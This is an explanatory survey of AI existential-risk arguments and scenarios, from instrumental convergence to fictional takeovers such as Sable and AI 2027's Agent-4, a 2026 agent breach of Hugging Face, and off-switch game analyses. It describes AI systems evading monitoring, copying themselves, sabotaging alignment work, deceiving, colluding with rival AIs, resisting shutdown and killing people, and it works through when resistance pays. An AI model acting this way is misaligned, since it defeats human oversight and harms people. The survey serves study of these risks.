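# Doomsday scenarios from a misaligned AI: switching it off, an uninhabitable Earth, and how probable each outcome is

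## What counts as doomsday, and the steps that lead there

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects in some other way. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing wrote of machines taking control in a posthumously published essay, which cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The risk became a research subject in the late 2000s, and by the 2020s some of the scientists who had built modern AI, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, were worried about it too.

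Terrorists or governments could cause harm on that scale by using AI against other people, and companies racing each other could cause it by deploying systems that nobody had tested properly. Most doomsday scenarios, though, involve a misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a scenario can end in shutdown, which means that people stop the running system. They might have to close a single job or stop every copy in the world, and it counts as shutdown however much people lose by doing it. The scenario can also end with the system still running and people losing the conditions they need to live.

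### How a system comes to have the wrong goals

Developers train a modern AI system rather than programming its goals directly. They repeatedly adjust it so that its behaviour scores better on some measure, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, describes two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the measure poorly reflects what the developers wanted. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers got better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither mechanism requires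 malice or even consciousness, a point central to Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026).

By this standard, almost any AI system is misaligned to some degree. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much, which would not kill anyone. A catastrophe requires more serious misalignment. Thorstad suggests that a system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or might value some goal so highly that achievable progress on it outweighs that harm.

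Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people may keep a misaligned system under control with enough safeguards. They also graded 19 studies of eight worrying properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in models up to mid-2025, and called loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality of the evidence and does not estimate a probability, and models have advanced considerably since then.

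In the summer of 2026, the two failures occurred together outside the laboratory. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, found that the incident involved a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the incident. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

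### Why many different goals favour the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a system with a modest goal can be harmful. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play if it is turned off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire resources that would help it play better, and similar reasons to copy itself, improve its algorithms and stop anyone from changing its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) allows exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, which Omohundro thought irrelevant to most real systems.

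Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turned the argument into two theses, which the 2014 book *Superintelligence* made famous. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system could have no aim except to calculate the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These means include surviving, keeping one's goals unaltered and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a small goal might keep using resources. One whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32, as long as checking had no downside and it had no better action available.

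The core of all this is a comparison. Let V stand for the expected success of a course of action, measured by the system's own goal. The system has a reason to keep running when

V(keep running) > V(accept shutdown),

with the costs of each course counted in. Sienicki and Sienicki stress how much depends on the particulars. The inequality can fail if the system has finished its task, if another system will take the task over, or if the goal itself gives weight to authorised interruption. And a trained system may never have learned to act on a reason that exists on paper.

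Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how often the inequality holds when an agent's goals are unknown, and models this ignorance by drawing the goals at random. Each position the agent could be in gives it a menu of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. One position confers more power than another if its menu includes everything on the other menu plus further options. Given some idealisation, survival confers more power than shutdown in this sense, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, which gets it the lottery it would have had after shutdown, or do something else. So survival cannot leave it worse off, whatever its goals. The same goes for free information and, more tenuously, for all-purpose resources such as money and computing power.

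Most real choices, though, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position by power can reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, with the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that assigns value 0 to one outcome and 1 to all the rest does better with A, which has an expected value of 1, compared with 11/12 for B. An agent that assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest does better with B, by 3/12 to 1/9. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goal. This problem mostly disappears when an agent can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, because that ability suits nearly every goal. Convergence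 is thus a poor guide to what AI agents will do when they have many rivals, but a better one when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from random desires and finds biases towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance. But on Tarsney's reading, Gallow does not count power among the convergent goals.

Thorstad objects to a later step. An agent may find power useful and still not pursue it, because it has other goals too. Money is useful for many purposes, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it. An agent that does pursue some power may also not pursue so much that humanity permanently loses its own. The argument for doomsday needs this much stronger claim, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. One of them rests on a theorem by Alexander Turner and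 colleagues (2021) about an agent that moves among a finite number of states. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer. Shutdown keeps the fewest open, because the agent cannot leave it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a vast network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it never returns. The theorem then implies that most agents should go there. Either they would, which gives us an easy way to prevent the danger, or the number of states an option keeps open is a poor guide to what agents do.

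That seems right about the theorem, but Thorstad's other reassurance is now less convincing. It is that a language model, asked whether it would give people tumours in order to cure cancer faster, gives the correct moral reasons for refusing. The Panel's gravest concern after the 2026 breach is that current training can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions, so understanding an instruction may not be enough to make a system follow it. The breach is only weak evidence about whether any system would go as far as disempowering humanity.

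### Three endpoints, and disasters that fall short of them

Sienicki and Sienicki divide doomsday into three endpoints. Extinction is the death of every human being. Irreversible collapse leaves some people alive but permanently unable to rebuild a viable civilization, even one unlike today's. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can never again steer the future. An AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world against human wishes, could lead to any of these endpoints.

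The definitions exclude even some enormous disasters. If a disaster killed seven of every eight people on Earth, about a billion would remain, roughly the world population in 1800. If they kept the means to rebuild and govern themselves, no endpoint would have occurred. If industry, trade and most governments broke down for three hundred years and the survivors' descendants then restored them, that would not count either, because the collapse would have been reversible.

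Loss of control can also be temporary. AI systems might run the world's armies and power grids for a decade, in defiance of every government, before people manage to shut them down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts a definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The decade-long example would meet this definition as an extremely costly case. Loss of control is permanent only if regaining it is impossible, and even permanent loss of control need not lead to extinction.

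Permanent collapse is hard to show because a society that has not recovered by some date may still recover later. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for a reason why it could not. To show extinction, one must also explain how the cause would reach everyone, since people live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses a different definition. It counts extinction, near-extinction (a human population drastically reduced over thousands of years) and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI holds political control but allows people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition would count that future as permanent disempowerment if people could never reverse it. Two estimates of the probability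 of "doom" may therefore differ only because they define the word differently. Cappelen and colleagues note that the stricter the definition, the lower the probability.

### Doomsday without a disaster

Let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about, and C the event that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total probability in two:

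P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The first term is the product P(C) × P(E | C), where P(E | C) is the conditional probability of an endpoint given that the catastrophe has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe has a probability of 10 per cent and that one such catastrophe in five leads to an endpoint. The first term is then 2 per cent. If the second term is 3 per cent, the total is 5 per cent, and someone who studied only disasters would miss more than half of it.

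The main candidate for the second term is a gradual loss of control. Governments and companies hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more capable or more reliable, and each transfer may be reasonable. Meanwhile, the institutions through which people could contest a decision, revise an objective or replace a system grow weaker, until there is no realistic way to restore them. People would then have lost control for good, even if parliaments still sat, the shops were full and nobody had died. Delegation alone does not amount to this, since people delegate all the time and keep the means to take decisions back. But the scenario is coherent, and dropping the second term means assuming that its probability is zero. People may also never try to shut anything down in this scenario, because there is no day on which things go visibly wrong.

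The conditional probability of doomsday given a catastrophe can mislead on its own. Suppose better safeguards prevent mostly the milder catastrophes, so that the probability of a catastrophe, P(C), falls from 10 to 4 per cent and the probability of one that ends in doomsday, P(E and C), falls from 2 to 1 per cent. The share of catastrophes that end in doomsday then rises from a fifth to a quarter, even though both outcomes have become less likely.

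### The questions in order

A well-known version of the whole argument, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six premises. Powerful AI agents will become feasible; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; some misaligned ones will seek power over people; this will scale to the disempowerment of all humanity; and that will be an existential catastrophe. The sequence stops at disempowerment and folds the whole contest over shutdown into a single premise. Judging whether people could stop the system, and whether they would die if they failed, takes a different set of questions:

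1. Is the system misaligned, and capable enough for that to matter? The wrong goals do little harm in a system that cannot act on them, and the case for convergence is strongest for systems that could actually win.
2. Would it accept shutdown? A misaligned system might, if its goal gives it too little reason to resist.
3. If it resisted, could people enforce shutdown, and at what cost? Much depends on whether the developers still hold the system or it has spread to computers they do not control.
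4. If they could not, what would kill people or ruin their habitat? The candidates include weapons, disease and an uninhabitable Earth, meaning a planet with no region left where people can live unaided.
5. Would a victorious AI spare anyone? On this turns the difference between extinction and permanent disempowerment.
6. How probable is each branch? Each answer is conditional on the ones before it, and the gradual loss of control, which can bypass questions 2 to 4 altogether, needs an estimate of its own.

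## The main scenarios and how they differ

Writers on AI risk mostly discuss four scenarios: a sudden takeover by one system, a takeover resulting from a race between companies and states, a failure across many systems, and a gradual disempowerment of people without a takeover. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how many systems matter, which largely determine whether people would have anything to switch off.

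### A sudden takeover by one system

The classic scenario comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and has four phases. At first, a system depends on its programmers for every improvement. Then it becomes better than they are at designing AI and starts improving itself, with each gain speeding up the next. It cooperates and prepares in secret at this stage, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. Bostrom called that position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely.

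This scenario involves a single dominant system because it assumes that AI improves quickly. If the advance from roughly human ability to something far beyond it takes days, the leading project can finish before its closest rival starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be making that advance at once. A dominant system might attack people because they could interfere with it, or its construction projects might destroy people's habitat.

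Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a starker version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a stop to AI development. They argue mainly that training will fail to give an AI the intended goals, just as badly as evolution failed with humans. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet people use contraception and join monasteries. Similarly, a chatbot trained to keep users talking might come to prefer artificial conversation partners, and a superintelligent chatbot with that preference would have no use for human ones.

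The book also includes a fictional extinction scenario. A company builds an AI called Sable with a new technique that makes a model far more capable when it runs on more chips at once. The company tests Sable on some hard mathematical problems, using every chip it has. During the test, Sable works out how to get past its monitoring, and copies of it end up on computers the company does not control. The copies steal cryptocurrency, rent more computing power and recruit human helpers.

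At first Sable does not kill everyone, because nobody would be left to maintain the data centres. It also puts off making itself superintelligent, since it cannot yet be sure that an improved version would keep its goals. Instead it releases a disease that causes cancer. Desperate for cures, people give it enormous computing power, and they deploy AI across the economy to replace lost workers. Sable uses the computing power to solve its own alignment problem. Once it is superintelligent and has machines to do the maintenance, it either kills people directly or lets its industry grow until the side effects kill them.

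Yudkowsky and Soares offer this story as an example and do not claim to know how the end would come. They are much surer of the result, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing the moves. But that comparison assumes a large gap in ability, which the invented technique creates almost overnight in the story. Without it, Sable might have spent months or years at intermediate levels of ability, where its developers could have caught it misbehaving. The best-known race scenario depends on whether catching an AI misbehaving is enough to prevent disaster.

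### A takeover that grows out of a race

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings, one of which is human extinction.

OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and it rewarded honesty reliably only where someone could check the answer. As a result, Agent-4 values research and its own growth, and treats the company's rules as an annoyance. The copies act collectively to preserve themselves, although a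 single copy does not resist shutdown, which is routine in research work.

OpenBrain's researchers find that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage those tasks. Probes of its internal activity keep signalling deception and takeover. None of this is proof, since the probes also give false alarms. With DeepCent only two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals rather than OpenBrain's.

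In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it makes itself indispensable instead. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Fear of China leads the United States to bring Agent-5 into its armed forces, while DeepCent's AI argues for the same step in Beijing. The two AIs secretly reach a deal. Under a peace agreement, both countries replace their systems with a single successor, which inherits the distorted goals of both. Robot factories build more factories until, in 2030, the only land left to expand into is where people live. Because people are in the way, and not out of hatred, the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

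In the alternative ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence stays under human control, but only a small group of executives and officials controls it.

At publication, 2027 was the team's single most likely year, and the median estimates were somewhat later. The team lengthened its forecasts during 2025 and then shortened them. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One reason for the change was a shorter estimated doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again.

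The AI Futures Project has also reworked the plot. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind it, and no longer assumes that the company can simply shut Agent-4 down. *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out what the team thinks should happen instead. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the US and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

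A later date would not make the extinction ending much less plausible. The 6–4 vote requires a rival close behind and evidence that falls short of proof, and both could occur in any year. Being able to read the AIs' reasoning would matter more. *AI 2027* concedes that if the systems that automate AI research still think in English that mostly reflects their actual reasoning, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story becomes more optimistic.

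### Failure spread over many systems

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that one AI system will surprise its creators and quickly overpower everyone. He expects AI to be in use throughout the economy before people lose control of it, and describes a slow decline that may end in a sudden breakdown.

The slow decline happens because some goals are much easier to measure than others. Trial and error works well for persuading someone to vote for a candidate, which is easy to measure over a short time, but badly for helping that person work out whether the candidate deserves the vote. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search a huge number of strategies for ones that improve the measured result. Law enforcement reduces complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People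 cope for a time by choosing better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to repair, and the repairs themselves depend on more optimisation of the same kind.

The breakdown comes from systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence tends to perform well because good performance earns it a larger role. Tests for good behaviour may then favour the systems that are best at appearing well behaved. Christiano does not know how common influence-seeking systems would be. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and only a narrow range of goals matches what developers intend. But developers improve successful systems step by step, so they might arrive at roughly the right goal before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

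For years these systems do useful work. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes a few of them fail, and each failure pushes others into conditions they never met in training. Systems that behaved well while it served them now have more to gain by controlling what is left. Military leaders might issue an order and find that nothing happens. Sienicki and Sienicki note that essential institutions may fail together if they depend on the same models or infrastructure, which would make such a cascade more likely. Smaller accidents could serve as a warning, but Christiano argues that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to act.

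Humanity could survive this scenario, but people would live among powerful systems that they probably could not get rid of. Christiano concedes that if AI improves fast enough, the same problems would arise inside one laboratory rather than across the world, and the result would look much more like the sudden takeover Bostrom describes.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even the breakdown is unnecessary, because incremental improvements in AI could be enough to disempower people. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI can weaken both kinds of influence. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated firms and has automated its police and army has much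 less practical reason to keep its citizens content.

Losses in one area can then speed up losses in another. Firms that grow rich from automation can lobby for rules that favour more of it, and AI-generated media can shape what voters think of those rules. A company that keeps people in charge on principle may lose business to one that does not. Christiano expects something similar between countries, where a state that sharply slows automation will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. In a harsher variant by Andrew Critch, automated firms compete until they have used up what people need to live.

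Permanence is the hardest part to establish, since people can reverse delegation while they keep the means to do so. Kulveit and colleagues give the best reason to think people might fail to reverse it, which is that they have little bargaining power once nobody needs their labour, taxes or military service.

### What there would be to shut down

| Scenario | Systems involved | Speed | Are deaths intended? | Endpoint | Would shutting down one system prevent it? |
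|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | One | Very fast at the decisive stage | Either intended or a by-product of expansion | Extinction | Yes, until it has copied itself elsewhere |
| Takeover out of a race | A few rivals, which later merge | Just under three years from the first warning signs to extinction | Intended, to clear space | Extinction | For a time, but a rival project could repeat the failure |
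| Failure over many systems | Very many | Years of slow decline, then a rapid cascade | By-product of the breakdown | Permanent disempowerment | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Very many, and the institutions that use them | Slow, with no decisive moment | No deaths needed | Permanent disempowerment | No |

In a sudden takeover, the target is clear because it is one model running on one company's computers, but people must act before it spreads. Even after spreading, the fictional AIs do not win immediately. Sable still needs people to maintain its hardware, and Agent-5 delays its coup because people could probably defeat it. An escaped system that depends on human labour remains vulnerable, although finding every copy is a much bigger job than closing one data centre.

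In the race scenario, OpenBrain still knows which system is under suspicion and where it runs, but the committee is unwilling to give up a two-month lead on circumstantial evidence. Stopping one project also leaves the others running. Suppose three companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of producing a system that takes over. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Permanently shutting down one company's systems reduces it only to 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. Real companies train their models in similar ways, so their risks are probably not independent, and discovering a misaligned system at one would be a reason to examine the others closely.

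When failure spreads over many systems, switching off any one of them would not stop it. If people remove an influence-seeking system, the pressures that favoured it will favour another like it. Removing all of them would mean switching off services that people by then rely on for policing, trade and defence. Christiano thinks reducing this dependence in advance would take an explicit, large-scale effort, which might be very expensive.

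Gradual disempowerment may not involve a rogue AI at all, since every system could be doing what its owner asked. To reverse it, people would have to undo years of dependence on AI in many industries, and probably in many countries together. They could still make political reforms, such as keeping human officials able to overrule AI systems, but these are very different from switching an AI off.

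### The case that AI is a normal technology

All four scenarios depend on more capable AI systems acquiring a great deal of power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that this will happen in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, as people and institutions adapt to it, and that it can and should remain a tool under human control. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

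Their account separates three steps that the scenarios tend to merge: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people slowly reorganise their work around those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned the whole factory layout. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still, with good reason, where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

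Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People would lose control only if an AI system's capability gave it power and it then acted against them. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, those who fear superintelligence expect capable systems to gain power and hope to align them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they want to prevent AI systems from gaining power. Their methods include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a process automatically, and giving each program access only to what its task requires.

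"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk it discusses, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could resolve the uncertainty. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The paper also doubts that an AI would turn the world's resources into paperclips, because a system would have to prove itself in smaller jobs before anyone gave it control of anything important. A robot that stole paperclips from a shop because it was told to be quick would not be given more responsibility. The paper acknowledges that a system might hide its goals until it had power, but treats deception as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it.

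This is a good argument against a literal-minded paperclip maximiser. It is weaker against Christiano's influence-seekers, which do small jobs well because that earns them larger ones. A good record in minor roles is therefore not enough to distinguish a trustworthy system from one that is waiting for more power. The essay also leaves out military AI, on the ground that it needs a deeper analysis of its own, but Agent-5 gets much of its power from the armed forces.

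Slow adoption does little to rule out gradual disempowerment, which can take decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That is plausible while the errors are visible and costly to the company that makes them, but less reassuring if AI performs well by every measure the company uses while the public loses influence. They take concentrated power and democratic decline very seriously, but think such risks are unlikely to be existential.

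### How that case stands in late 2026

Some of this dispute is about predictions that can be tested over time. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82 per cent reached incompatible conclusions. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over matters such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

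Narayanan and Kapoor made two unusually definite predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique published in 2026, says predictions in both areas have already been falsified or soon will be. The persuasion prediction will be hard to settle, because in a realistic test the AI would have to talk people into harming themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor had already complained that participants in existing experiments are asked to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity.

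The same critique accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but the race scenario does not depend on the wider labour market. AI agents already write much of the code at the companies that develop them and do a growing share of the research. In that scenario, OpenBrain likewise keeps Agent-4 for internal use, so hospitals, regulators and factories do not slow the cycle in which AI improves AI. Slow adoption of AI in most of the economy would therefore be weak evidence about how fast that cycle can run.

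In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their thesis as the claim that risks materialise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 challenges this claim, because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into the company's systems. The claim survives if an evaluation with real-world access counts as deployment, but then deployment can begin before a company has decided to release anything. The incident is weaker evidence against their broader position, since people did stop the agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor have always expected accidents and argued for preparing to contain them.

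Narayanan and Kapoor maintain their thesis in their recent work. In the guide, they extend it to AI that improves itself, arguing that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 on why AI has not replaced software engineers and will not. Another, from August, reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid concern but said that the effects of new capabilities will take decades to arrive because there are so many bottlenecks.

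The August finding may not last, given how quickly agents are improving at research. The authors say the thesis could survive without it, as long as the outside limits hold. Those limits include people's ability to stop a running system. Whether people can rely on that ability depends partly on how a capable system with the wrong goals responds when they try.

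## Whether a misaligned system would accept being switched off

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought our species would feel greatly humbled even then, but he did not ask whether a machine would allow itself to be switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later gave the usual reason for doubting that it would. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

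*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analyzes when a robot would have a reason to disable its off switch.

### A robot that wants what people want

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but is unsure what that is. It has some action in mind and moves first, with three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch.
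- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off.

Let U be the value of the action to the human. Both players receive U if the action happens and 0 if the robot ends up off. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Let p(U) be the chance that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U, and let E stand for an average over the robot's beliefs. Waiting is then worth E[p(U)U], acting at once is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two choices:

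D = E[p(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a human, D is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Because the human stops only the bad actions, the robot loses nothing by waiting and may gain.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to an action being worth +10 and 0.2 to it being worth −20. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot defers to a perfect judge, the judge permits the action in the good case and blocks it in the bad one, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. D is therefore 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot has an incentive to keep its off switch working even though it expects the action is probably good.

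People make mistakes, however. If the judge errs with probability q in either case, deferring yields

0.8 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.2 × q × 20 = 8 − 12q,

which is an instance of a general formula from Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. Deferring beats acting at once only while q is below one third. With a judge who is wrong 40 per cent of the time, deferring yields 3.2, and a robot devoted to human interests would do better to disable the switch.

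The more confident the robot is, the less error it can tolerate from the human judge. If it puts the chance of the good outcome at 99 per cent instead of 80, acting at once yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1q, where q is the judge's error rate, so deferring is better only if the judge errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident would treat competent adults the same way. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them, and the loss of value grows with the number of actions it has to choose between.

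Even if the human never makes a mistake, the original game has another difficulty. It assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which is least plausible for the very capable systems that people worry about. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0.

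If the assistant always asks permission, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals. Full communication between the two would remove the problem, since whichever of them then knew everything could decide. But Garber and colleagues prove that telling the human more, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the AI defer less.

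### A system with a goal of its own

These results all concern a robot that is trying to serve people. The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* depends on that assumption, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that even robots that learn human values by observing people may disobey a shutdown command if their model of those values is wrong. This defeats the purpose of a shutdown button, which is meant to work when other safeguards have failed.

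A misaligned system need not be trying to learn human values at all. Keep the numbers from the example, but let +10 and −20 measure success at a fixed goal of the system's own, such as making paperclips. Acting at once is still worth 4. People still decide whether to allow the action, but they judge it by their own interests, so their decision gives the system no information about whether the action will produce paperclips. If they allow it with probability p, waiting is worth

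p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p.

The system's expected payoff, 4p, is less than 4 unless permission is certain. It is 3.2 at p = 0.8 and 3.96 at p = 0.99. Any chance of shutdown lowers the expected payoff by 4(1 − p). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same result by replacing the human with a random event, such as a lightning strike. The system loses nothing from a possible shutdown only if the action was not worth taking.

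People are worse for the system than lightning in one respect, because they are more likely to stop a plan if it would harm them. If a plan is so harmful that people would allow it only one time in ten, waiting for their decision lowers the system's expected payoff from 4 to 0.4. The system therefore has the strongest incentive to resist when its plan is one that people most need to stop. Better human judgement made the helpful robot more willing to wait, but it makes this system less willing, because a good judge is more likely to see what it is doing.

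The calculation so far applies to resistance that carries no penalty and always works. Suppose now that an attempt to disable the switch succeeds with probability s, and that people shut the system down for good if the attempt fails. Resisting is then worth 4s and waiting 4p, so the system should wait whenever s is smaller than p. A weak system whose operators approve most of its requests has a good reason to wait. If it later becomes much better at evading people, the same goal gives it a reason to resist, so years of obedience are weaker evidence of future obedience than they seem.

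### Making a system indifferent to its switch

One response is to design the system's goal so that shutdown does not interfere with it, rather than relying on the system's wish to help. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives to resist. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

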